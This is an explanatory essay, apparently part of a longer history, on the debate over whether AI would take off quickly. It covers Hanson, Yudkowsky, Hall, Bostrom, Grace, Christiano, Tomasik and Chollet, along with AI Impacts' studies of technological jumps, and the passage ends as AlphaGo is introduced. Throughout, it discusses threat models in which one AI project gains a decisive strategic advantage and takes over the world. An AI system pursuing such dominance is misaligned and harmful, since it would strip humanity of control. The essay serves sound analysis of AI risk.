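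Hanson thought instead that humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely because they could copy one another's discoveries, which then spread and outlived their inventors. On that reading, the advantage belonged to a large population that shared what it knew. The comparison is also biased towards a single winner, because chimpanzees couldn't borrow genes for a better brain, whereas rival laboratories can read papers, hire staff and copy products.

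The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is decent evidence that a modest change in brain design can have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly those effects follow, since the first cities appeared tens of thousands of years after the first modern human brains.

Early in the debate, Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. At the end, he estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. That is a doubling every two or three hours, hundreds of times as fast as even the next economy Hanson forecast. He complained that Yudkowsky's argument relied on new abstractions that nobody had tested on ordinary cases. Yudkowsky answered that a truly new process might have no ordinary cases.

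Hanson thought whole brain emulation was more likely to come first than hand-coded AI. Engineers would scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it as software. They could do this without understanding how intelligence works, so they wouldn't need a decisive insight about architecture.

### Architecture or knowledge

In a post titled "I Heart Cyc", Hanson accepted Lenat's diagnosis that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and concluded that people overrate architecture. He also agreed with Lenat that AI researchers had started from scratch too often and needed to work together on larger stores of knowledge, though he didn't think Cyc was close to success.

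Yudkowsky objected that Cyc didn't contain knowledge in the relevant sense. He had argued in 2002 that if you replaced every label in such a program with a random name, nobody could work out which one used to mean "hamburger" and which one "chair". He also thought that an AI would struggle to use facts it had received ready-made, because it would lack the related ideas it would have picked up while learning them and might be unable to modify what it hadn't made. He believed that an AI with the right architecture could quickly gather its own knowledge.

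This dispute mattered because it bore on how many builders AGI would have. Collecting knowledge by hand takes many people, and almost everyone can use the result, so those who collect it have a strong reason to pool it or sell it. One small group might have an insight about architecture and could keep it secret.

But they were arguing about two separate questions at once, whether an AI needs a vast amount of knowledge and whether people have to enter it. A fairly simple program that read an enormous library would need both a good learning method and a great deal of human knowledge, so it would not fit neatly with either side's position.

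### Could AIs trade parts?

Modern firms make very little of what they use. A carmaker buys steel, software, electricity and legal advice, and would do much worse if it produced them all itself. In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that futurists tend to forget this when they imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories or minds. He expected the same division of labour in AI. New technologies often begin in many incompatible forms, then settle on standards as people find out what works. He thought an AI that could use modules and knowledge from hundreds of other projects would beat one that had to make everything itself.

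Yudkowsky pointed to the state of AI in 2008. A chess programmer could get a database of old games, but nobody sold ready-made understanding that would work in both a chess program and a speech recogniser, because each system represented what it had learned in its own way. He argued that moving part of one AI into another might be a hard research problem in itself, and that the leading AI could be far ahead by the time anyone solved it.

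He had noticed this lack of sharing much earlier. In 2002 he was surprised that almost nobody had reused Eurisko's methods, even as an outside tool for adjusting other programs, and that Cyc apparently didn't use them either. At that time he mainly blamed researchers' attitudes, because they treated Eurisko as a failed theory of intelligence rather than a collection of useful parts. He also noted that its code wasn't available. If attitudes and secrecy were the main obstacles, sharing could improve quickly once it became profitable.

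Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to exchange memories and skills directly, with far less effort than people need to teach one another. This fits his later view if the AIs are copies or close relatives, since they would represent things in the same way. Sharing would then be easy within a project and hard between projects, which is the most favourable situation for a local takeoff. Conditions for a local takeoff would be less favourable if everyone adopted the same basic design.

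### Hall's case for specialising

J. Storrs Hall, an AI and nanotechnology researcher, doubted that a single mind could improve itself without limit. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) noted that individual scientists often become set in their ways and miss what is wrong with a theory. Science as a whole does better because some maverick eventually tries a different approach, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, so takeoff would be slower than many people feared.

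He turned this into an economic argument at a 2008 conference on general intelligence, and the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* set it out the following year. Imagine a new AI about as capable as one person, which has to decide how to spend its time:

1. About 30,000 people in the United States work on the sciences of the mind. Assume that together they improve AI about as fast as Moore's law, the long-running exponential trend in computer chips.
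2. Working alone on its own design, the AI adds about as much as one of those people, which is almost nothing.
3. It would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on the hardware and software that everyone else is improving.
4. If it happens to be brilliant at designing hardware, it should sell hardware designs and buy its software.

Hall argued that the market would keep growing as other people used cheap AIs too, so an AI could not count on eventually growing large enough to do without it. You may get better at making chips, he wrote, but so will Intel. He thought this held even if the AI devoted all its resources to improvement and only 300 researchers were needed to match Moore's law.

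Hall still allowed for fast progress. He also imagined all 30,000 researchers resigning in favour of AI copies of themselves and spending their salaries on computers to run the copies. As hardware and software improved, this workforce would slightly more than triple every year and equal about 5 billion people after a decade. He regarded that as an upper limit, because real trends flatten out and the slowest part of a system holds back the rest.

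The argument is strong against one human-level AI working alone in a basement, but it depends on two assumptions that Yudkowsky would reject. The first is that an AI is about as productive as a person at improving AI. Its speed and its access to its own code might make it much more productive, and Yudkowsky left a comment under the essay pointing readers to his posts on this. The second is that the best improvements are for sale. A company that found a much better learning method might prefer to use it privately.

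Hall's thought experiment also suggests an objection to his conclusion. If 30,000 AI researchers do better than one, a single company with enough computers could run all 30,000 and have them specialise and exchange results without trading with outsiders. Specialisation would then be compatible with a single builder, and the important question would be how much of the world's computing power that builder had.

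### The live debate of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists did. Yudkowsky argued that they would. The audience favoured him by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said this probably meant little, because contrarians usually win such votes.

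The wording was better than in 2008 because it asked about shares of control rather than the speed of growth. In his summary afterwards, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights were into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. He thought Yudkowsky's outcome required many such insights, which human researchers couldn't simply adopt because using them took a new kind of mind. One team would have to find a powerful one first, and its AI would then have to find the rest faster than everyone else in the field combined. Hanson considered this possible but very unlikely, because most progress in most fields comes from small innovations.

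Yudkowsky again relied on humans and chimpanzees to show that general insights of this kind exist. Hanson conceded a little on Cyc, which had a great deal of knowledge by then but still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more knowledge, or that Lenat might have collected the wrong knowledge or stored it in the wrong format. The last possibility is close to Yudkowsky's complaint, since the format in which a mind stores knowledge is part of its architecture.

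### Predictions that later evidence could test

Neither side made a dated forecast that would settle the debate, but their arguments imply different things about how AI would develop before any takeoff.

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between projects | Little, because different designs can't easily use one another's parts | A great deal, through leaks, common standards and trade | AIs buy most of their improvements from others |
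| Size of the winning team | Possibly very small, if it has the right insights | No small team wins; a large part of the economy advances together | A large community of people and AIs |
| Accumulated knowledge | A good architecture gathers what it needs | The main bottleneck, best met by a large shared store | Spread among specialists, with no single mind holding enough |

Yudkowsky also expected a good enough program to need little hardware, and thought an ordinary 2008 desktop computer might be able to run a human-level mind. If so, the price of computers wouldn't keep small teams from building one.

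Some predictions in a column could prove right and others wrong. For example, a few simple ideas might drive most of the progress but spread to every laboratory within months, which would support Yudkowsky on insight and Hanson on sharing. Or knowledge might matter as much as Hanson thought, but one rich company might collect nearly all of it from public sources without needing to trade with anyone.

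## Bostrom's model of a single project and Hanson's reply, 2013 to 2014

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about which precedents to trust. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn it into a question about what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. Whether it takes off depends on these returns, meaning how much thinking each round adds.

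Like Turing, he illustrated his point with a nuclear pile. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, so Turing's supercritical pile is one with k above 1. In the first working pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to monitor it and shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

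So growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on what it earns. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory has long rounds, while one that rewrites its own code or rents more computers has short ones. Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- **k well below 1.** Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so self-improvement fizzles out. Millions of copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one.
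- **k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up the whole economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **k well above 1, with short rounds.** The first AI to get there improves so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. This was his own view.

The historical evidence Yudkowsky collected doesn't clearly favour any of them. In computer chess, each doubling of computing power adds only roughly the same number of rating points. But better software let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covered every case, and that people should model the causes of the growth curves.

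Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. He supposed that computer speeds double every 18 months because human engineers work at a constant pace. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe that number, but he thought it would be a strange coincidence if chips became harder to improve just as the engineers sped up.

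Yudkowsky approached the question of who would own the result by comparing countries' economic growth. If knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the country with the most should keep increasing its lead, yet China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. He attributed this to China's ability to easily import what others had already discovered. Whether one AI project would keep increasing its lead therefore depends on whether its rivals can import its discoveries.

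As in 2008, he thought that secrecy and incompatible designs favoured a single winner. He added that a small number of leading projects would also favour one, as would a late jump in ability, which could turn a seven-day lead into an enormous technological gap. He expected a shared takeoff under roughly the opposite conditions.

But Yudkowsky also thought that large enough returns would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. In his deliberately absurd example, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. He leaned towards a single winner mostly because he expected very large returns, although the faster progress of open-source chess programs had moved him noticeably towards Hanson's view.

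### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea of a single winning project to a much wider audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He counted a takeoff as complete only when an AI was vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, and used a simple equation to explain why:

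rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a hundred researchers raise a program's test score by ten points in one year and five points in the next. Their optimisation power has stayed the same, so recalcitrance has doubled.

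In *Superintelligence 6*, her guide to the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that the equation is true by definition. Recalcitrance is calculated from the effort and the gain, so no observation could contradict the equation. The predictions come from Bostrom's claims about how effort and recalcitrance would change.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level. One missing insight might hold AI back for years while everything else is ready, and finding it might take the system from below human level to far above it. Or a system might have two ways of solving problems, one specialised and one general. Improving the general one wouldn't affect the system's performance until it overtook the specialised one, and then the whole system would start to improve quickly. A new human-level AI might also read the whole internet, or run on far more hardware as soon as someone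 paid for it.

Participants in the discussion under Grace's guide reasonably replied that if reading the internet and adding hardware are such easy ways to improve an AI, its builders will probably have used them long before it reaches human level. This happened with language models, which were trained on much of the internet while still far below human level at most tasks. The missing insight is harder to rule out, but it could delay almost any technology, so it isn't a special reason to expect a jump in AI.

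### The crossover

Bostrom's other claim was that optimisation power would rise. Some of it comes from the system itself and the rest from outside, so the equation becomes

dI/dt = (O_system + O_outside) / R

where I is intelligence and R is recalcitrance. Early on, nearly all the effort comes from outside, from the project's staff and from everyone whose tools and research they use. The crossover is the point beyond which the system's own actions contribute most of its further improvement. This is where recursive self-improvement takes over.

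One of Bostrom's worked cases assumes constant recalcitrance and reaches infinite intelligence after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, in which Yudkowsky's institute defends the book, says that Bostrom offered such equations "for illustration only" and expected the assumption to fail near physical limits at the latest. The result also requires optimisation power to grow more than proportionally with intelligence, as with an exponent above 1 in Yudkowsky's 1998 equation.

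Grace rewrote the chapter's argument as a list of steps, and added assumptions that it seemed to need. In shortened form, it goes like this:

1. When AI reaches human level, its recalcitrance stays steady or falls.
2. People put more effort into AI, so optimisation power rises.
3. The high ratio of effort to recalcitrance either produces explosive growth directly or means that crossover is close.
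4. After crossover, optimisation power grows with the system's own ability.
5. Recalcitrance doesn't rise much before superintelligence.
6. Human-level AI therefore becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.

She didn't find the argument convincing and thought the third step was the most controversial. To show how far an ordinary organisation is from crossover, she imagined that Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very weak. Google would get near crossover only if its products provided most of what its employees needed to do their work.

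More money may not close that distance. Grace studied renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress. This is only one field, and she chose it partly because its funding had been unstable. But her finding is a reason to be careful about the second step too, because more spending doesn't always buy proportionally more useful effort.

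The crossover is also harder to reach for one project than for AI as a whole, because the project has to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does, including other AI projects. All the world's AI systems together might do most AI research while each project still got most of its improvements from outside. Grace noted in the next week's discussion that if the rest of the world supplies most of a project's improvements before crossover, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar speed.

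### From a lead to a single ruling power

Bostrom connected the speed of a takeoff to the number of winners through the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In past technological races, such as those for nuclear weapons and rockets, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead.
2. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader may finish before the runner-up begins. Even if both have begun, accelerating growth can leave the runner-up far behind.
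3. The leader then has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to dominate the world completely.
4. The leader uses the advantage to form a singleton, a single decision-making body powerful enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

The last step isn't automatic, because a group of people with such an advantage might not use it. They might, for example, be unwilling to gamble everything on success. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to use the advantage.

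He also thought that the winning project might be quite small. If most of the necessary insights were already published, a small team might only have to combine them and add the last piece. But then nearly all of the system would come from distributed development. The team's advantage would be the last piece, so the team would need to grow very quickly before other teams found it too.

Grace added that very capable AI doesn't necessarily give anyone a strategic advantage. All the copies of an AI might together be far more productive than humanity, but they don't act as a single agent if thousands of people and companies control them.

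In a guest contribution to her guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate. The group usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people can use it. If the group continues alone, its further research is slower than the rest of the world's, unless its technological lead outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such an increase was conceivable but unlikely.

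A reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the world, since it might only need to defeat the most important armies or steal faster than others could produce. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought governments were more likely to seize a hugely productive firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He took more seriously the possibility that the relative value of different resources could suddenly change. If AI research capacity grew from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Even then, the change would have to surprise other investors, who would otherwise have bought that capacity first.

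### Hanson's reply

Hanson reviewed the book in a 2014 essay, "I Still Don't Get Foom". He again accepted fast growth but not a local takeoff, in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would take over the world within weeks. He complained that Bostrom mostly assumed this could happen and then discussed how to control the result.

Hanson mainly asked how a small project could innovate so much faster than everyone else. Other people are already trying as hard as they can to improve software, including the tools used to write it. A better tool may well help its makers build the next one, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much, the makers gain little advantage.

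Bostrom's graph obscures this problem. It shows one system's ability rising past two lines, representing the abilities of a single person with the usual technological aids and of humanity as a whole. Both lines are flat because Bostrom fixed them at roughly their 2014 level. But the usual aids include all the software on sale. Hanson pointed out that the line for a person could stay flat in practice only if other people's tools hardly improved during the takeoff and the project kept its innovations to itself.

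Software teams normally sell access to their improvements and use the income to pay for further work, while their customers find new uses for the product and build on it. A project that keeps its improvements secret gives up this income and much of what it could have learned from customers. But it can still read published research and buy other people's software, so it may receive far more than it gives. It would lose this advantage if its rivals became secretive as well.

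Hanson also thought that a project couldn't raise an AI's intelligence by improving just one part of it. He used "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised modules in the brain or in software. An AI that performs or innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. A project that wanted to become a much better innovator would have to make much better versions of all of them. He didn't think a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce that much innovation.

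Hanson compared the single project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who has heard that something called industry is coming and will involve iron and coal. The blacksmith might imagine forging an industry himself and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed down, but industry required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson anticipated and rejected the obvious objection that a better general learning method might improve thousands of abilities at once. He thought that being much better at learning means being much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, and that nobody was likely to find a powerful new theory of learning in general. His evidence was fairly thin. He said that in his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended twenty years earlier, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He also thought software might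 take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow.

He made one exception, for whole brain emulation, where he thought a sudden jump was at least plausible because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. But he thought such a jump would move intelligence from people to machines rather than create more of it.

Two years later Hanson restated the case in his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, Hanson also allowed for a project that wins by stealing resources rather than by innovating. He compared the local explosion to a comic-book plot about a supervillain and gave fifteen short arguments against it, including that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research. When a reader complained that the works Hanson cited were weaker than his confident summaries suggested,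 Muehlhauser agreed.

### A toy example

Some simple arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. The numbers here are only an illustration, not an estimate of how AI will develop.

Suppose a project has 1 unit of capability and the rest of the world has 1,000. If both grow at the same percentage rate, the rest of the world stays 1,000 times as capable, whether they double every century or every day. Very fast growth alone therefore isn't enough for a small project to take over.

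If the world's capability doubles every year and the project's doubles every month, they are equal after about 11 months, with nearly 1,900 units each. A month later, the project is almost twice as capable as the world. A small project can therefore catch up quickly if it grows much faster than everyone else for most of a year, but Hanson asked why it would grow that much faster.

The other way to get a large gap is through increasing returns, where doubling a project's capability more than doubles its rate of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the resulting curve is a hyperbola. Suppose each project's growth is proportional to the square of its capability and the two projects share nothing. One starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1:

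| Leader | Rival | Leader's capability divided by rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 110 | 10 | 11 |
| Infinite | 11 | Infinite |

The two projects appear closely matched for a long time, and then the leader pulls far ahead. If dI/dt = aI², then I(t) = I₀/(1 − aI₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(aI₀), so the project that starts with the higher I₀ reaches that point first. No real system reaches infinity, but a 10% lead could become enormous before physical limits slowed the leader down.

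This result depends on the projects sharing nothing. Economists use "spillover" to mean the part of one group's advances that others can use. Suppose each project's percentage growth is proportional to its own capability plus whatever share of its rival's capability spills over to it. With full spillover, both grow at the same percentage rate and the lead stays at 1.1. By the time the rival has grown a thousandfold, the lead has risen only to about 1.15 if 90% spills over, but to about 2.9 if half does.

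Increasing returns also don't favour small projects as such. In the earlier example, the project has 1 unit of capability and the rest of the world has 1,000. If both grow at a rate proportional to the square of their capability, and people in the rest of the world share everything with one another, the world's capability becomes infinite when the project's has reached only 1.001. The project has a chance only if the world's 1,000 units are divided among many separate groups that can't use one another's work.

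### Which assumptions carry the argument

The speed of takeoff matters less than it seems. Bostrom gave reasons to expect rapid improvement in a system that reaches human level, but most of them would apply to every project that reached it at about the same time. To overtake the world, a small project would need an improvement that raises its growth rate far above everyone else's, and it would have to keep that advantage until it caught up. Bostrom's equation describes a single system and has no term for what others gain from it, although he listed the spread of ideas among the factors that affect how far ahead the leader is.

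The claim about returns also needs more evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad later argued that Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough support. But even strongly increasing returns would fit Hanson's picture of a world that grows together, as long as most improvements spread. For a single project to win, it would also have to be true that few improvements spread to others, or that returns came so fast that nobody had time to copy them.

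Returns and spillover also affect each other, because the faster a project can benefit from using a discovery privately, the stronger its reason to hide it. Yudkowsky accepted that AI projects might sell most of their innovations, for the same reason that a novelist sells a book to many thousands of readers instead of keeping it at home. But a project that could use a discovery to take over the world in five seconds would be foolish to sell it for a billion dollars.

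## Critics' accounts of AI progress and the test of AlphaGo, 2014 to 2021

Hanson had explained why he doubted that one project could far outpace everyone else, but he had written less about how AI would advance instead. Other critics described this in more detail over the next few years. Meanwhile, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built a Go-playing program that seemed to be a counterexample to their accounts.

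### Tomasik's replies to Bostrom

Tomasik picked out six of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff and answered each of them, while allowing that Bostrom might be right.

Bostrom had suggested that a single missing insight might be holding AI back. Tomasik looked for precedents and found few. Neural networks had developed in stages over decades, and he thought the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning cut error rates by perhaps half. Such an improvement can be worth a lot of money, but it falls far short of the many orders of magnitude required for a hard takeoff. The closest example he could find of a single step transforming a country's position was nuclear weapons, which he suspected were an outlier.

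Like the participants in Grace's discussion, Tomasik expected an AI's builders to let it read the internet long before it reached human level. He reasoned that reading ability develops gradually, so an AI that reads like a six-year-old would come before one that reads like a ten-year-old. He added that humanity has already read most of the internet, because humans wrote it.

Two more of Bostrom's reasons concerned the money and researchers that human-level AI would attract. Tomasik guessed that an arms race might multiply funding by 10 or 50, which would turn one human-level AI into 50. But he expected the rush to start earlier, because companies and armies would invest before a system was fully human-level. He was right about the timing, since by 2025 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI that still fell short of doing nearly all the mental work people can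 do.

Tomasik thought AI's self-improvement feedback loop was less unusual than Bostrom did, because the world economy also feeds its output back into growth and has grown exponentially without exploding. But he conceded that digital minds would be fast and easy to copy. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. He considered this perhaps the best argument for a takeoff that looks rapid to people. He did not think it was an argument for a single winner, because any rich group close behind could buy computers and do the same.

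Bostrom's remaining reason was that a project focuses all its effort on one system, while most of the world's talent is busy with other things. Tomasik replied that even Watson, the *Jeopardy!* program, had depended on other people's tools. Winning a quiz show was a tiny advance compared with the one a project would need to take over the world, so he asked how many more people the larger advance would require. He had no estimate either, but he thought this question was a main point of contention between the two camps.

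These replies mostly rest on Tomasik's doubt that general intelligence has a crucial set of components that must all be in place before any of it works. He argued that engineers can build partial versions, use people or narrower programs to fill the gaps, sell the result, and then make each component more general over time. If human intelligence is 1 and an AI that can build better AI is 2, he wrote, ordinary software takes us to 1.1, then 1.2, and so on. He compared picturing a human-level AI arriving in the present world to picturing a Tyrannosaurus in a modern city.

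This describes fairly well how companies later sold chatbots and coding assistants that were useful but unreliable. Tomasik was less accurate about how the components would come together. He thought the hard part would be connecting narrow modules into an agent with common sense and the ability to plan, and he doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning or something like it would avoid this problem. The language models that proved Lenat wrong about common sense are also evidence against Tomasik's view.

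### Bottlenecks

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for neural networks, accepted that AI could help improve AI but denied that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he argued that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part soon makes another part the bottleneck.

For example, suppose an AI project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the whole project becomes about five times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast as it was originally, because the experiments would take as long as before.

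Chollet believed that science as a whole works like this. In another essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he wrote that every field he knew made roughly linear progress. Astral Codex Ten mentions research with a similar result, in which discoveries come at a constant rate even though the number of researchers grows exponentially.

Chess ratings, which Yudkowsky had also discussed, may be another example, but whether progress in chess counts as linear depends partly on the units. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, showed that ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The rating scale is logarithmic, however. A player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line on this scale is exponential growth in the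 odds.

Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect a slower takeoff, but the leading laboratory can still keep its lead if every laboratory has to wait for the same chips. A bottleneck works against a single project mainly when outsiders control the scarce input and sell it to everyone.

Chollet also objected to treating intelligence as something inside one brain. He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, and that most of it depends on the surrounding culture. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with an example about predicting coin flips. One program always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin. A second program uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of

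(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of landing heads. After a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well as the first program on the 73% coin, and it also learns to predict any other biased coin. A person can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule never will. None of the three is good at every conceivable problem, but each is more general than the one before.

That seems right, but it shows only that generality comes in degrees, not that one project could find a much more general design before anyone else. Yudkowsky also wrote that it mattered little whether an AI was "a hundred agents or a single agency", as long as it pursued its goals coherently. His prediction therefore depended less on one unified design than his critics often assumed.

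### Hanson on lumpiness

In September 2019, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, interviewed Hanson for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people should expect AI to be about as lumpy as past innovation, which isn't very lumpy. His most concrete measure was citations. In every academic field, a few papers get far more citations than the rest but still account for a fairly small share of the total. He also described how the best locomotives had improved since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up only a small part of the overall improvement. As he had argued about Engelbart, big ideas usually need many small ones too, which smooths out their effects.

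Citations are an imperfect measure of this, because a paper can improve a system enormously without being cited more than its rivals. They also cover only published work, whereas the local takeoff that Hanson argued against would probably start with something unpublished.

Hanson also used lumpiness to think about timing. If AGI could arrive in one lump after an average wait of 200 years, there would be a 0.5% chance of it every year, including the next one. If it needs many small advances, people can see roughly how far along they are. He still thought AI was at least a century away, and that experienced researchers in the field would agree it wasn't close. His error may have been about the speed of progress rather than its lumpiness, since many small advances can come quickly.

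He also named evidence that would change his mind, such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to measure how often technology jumps ahead of its earlier trend. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years, those five years brought 100 years' worth of progress, so the jump was 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

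They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Most of these came from trends too noisy or sparse for the jump to mean much. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them all:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in structure height
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in ship size
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in message speed
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in crossing speed
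- the George Washington Bridge, in bridge span
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, in altitude
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power per weight
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987, in operating temperature

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain them. They call the figure a loose upper bound. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and supposed that a stricter test might confirm a third of them, or 8% of the total.

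The two AI trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were smooth. Chess ratings never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom by winning an image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, although that trend covered just two years. Grace acknowledged that two cases aren't many.

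Grace noticed that many of the jumps didn't matter much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. Jumps were far more common in features like size than in measures of what people wanted from a technology. Some famous inventions, such as penicillin, produced no jump in any trend that the researchers checked.

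Others came from crossing a threshold. Early aeroplanes were no faster than ocean liners, but by 1919, when they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, they were about four times as fast. Their speed and range had both grown steadily, but someone watching only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning of the jump. AI could plausibly surprise people in the same way, since a program may need several abilities before it can do a whole job.

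The study also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that relationship is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

The study is less informative about who wins. It measured how far each advance exceeded the world's previous best, not how far its maker was ahead of the runner-up or how long the lead lasted. For example, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the Soviet Union tested its first one only four years after the United States.

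### A slightly worse AI comes first

In 2018 Christiano turned the case for gradual progress into a prediction about economic growth. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, output was doubling about every 25 years at the time, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%.

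His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.
2. If many people want it, and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will build the worse version first.
3. An AI slightly less capable than one that could transform the world would still be extremely valuable.
4. That AI will therefore have changed the world a great deal before the decisive one arrives.

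Christiano expected AI progress to follow a smooth curve that becomes extremely steep, though he gave about a one-in-three chance to the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky expected. People called the smooth version a "slow" takeoff. The name is misleading, because AI would have large effects sooner than in a sudden takeoff, and growth of 19% a year would be faster than any large economy has managed for long. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* clears up much of the confusion by separating fast progress from discontinuous progress.

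The same essay describes two ways the argument could fail. A technology may not work at all until every piece is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. Or so few people may be working on it that one group can make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else notices. The Wright brothers did this with a wind tunnel, a light engine and a method of control, when very little of the world's research went into flight. The second exception seems unlikely to apply to AGI, given how much companies would pay for it. The first is harder to rule out, because nobody knows whether intelligence has such a threshold.

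If Christiano is right, a leading project would also gain less from being first. Its rivals and customers would already have AI nearly as good, and they could use it to compete, defend themselves or do research.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Before 2015, the best Go programs needed a head start of several stones against top professionals. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, without a head start. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

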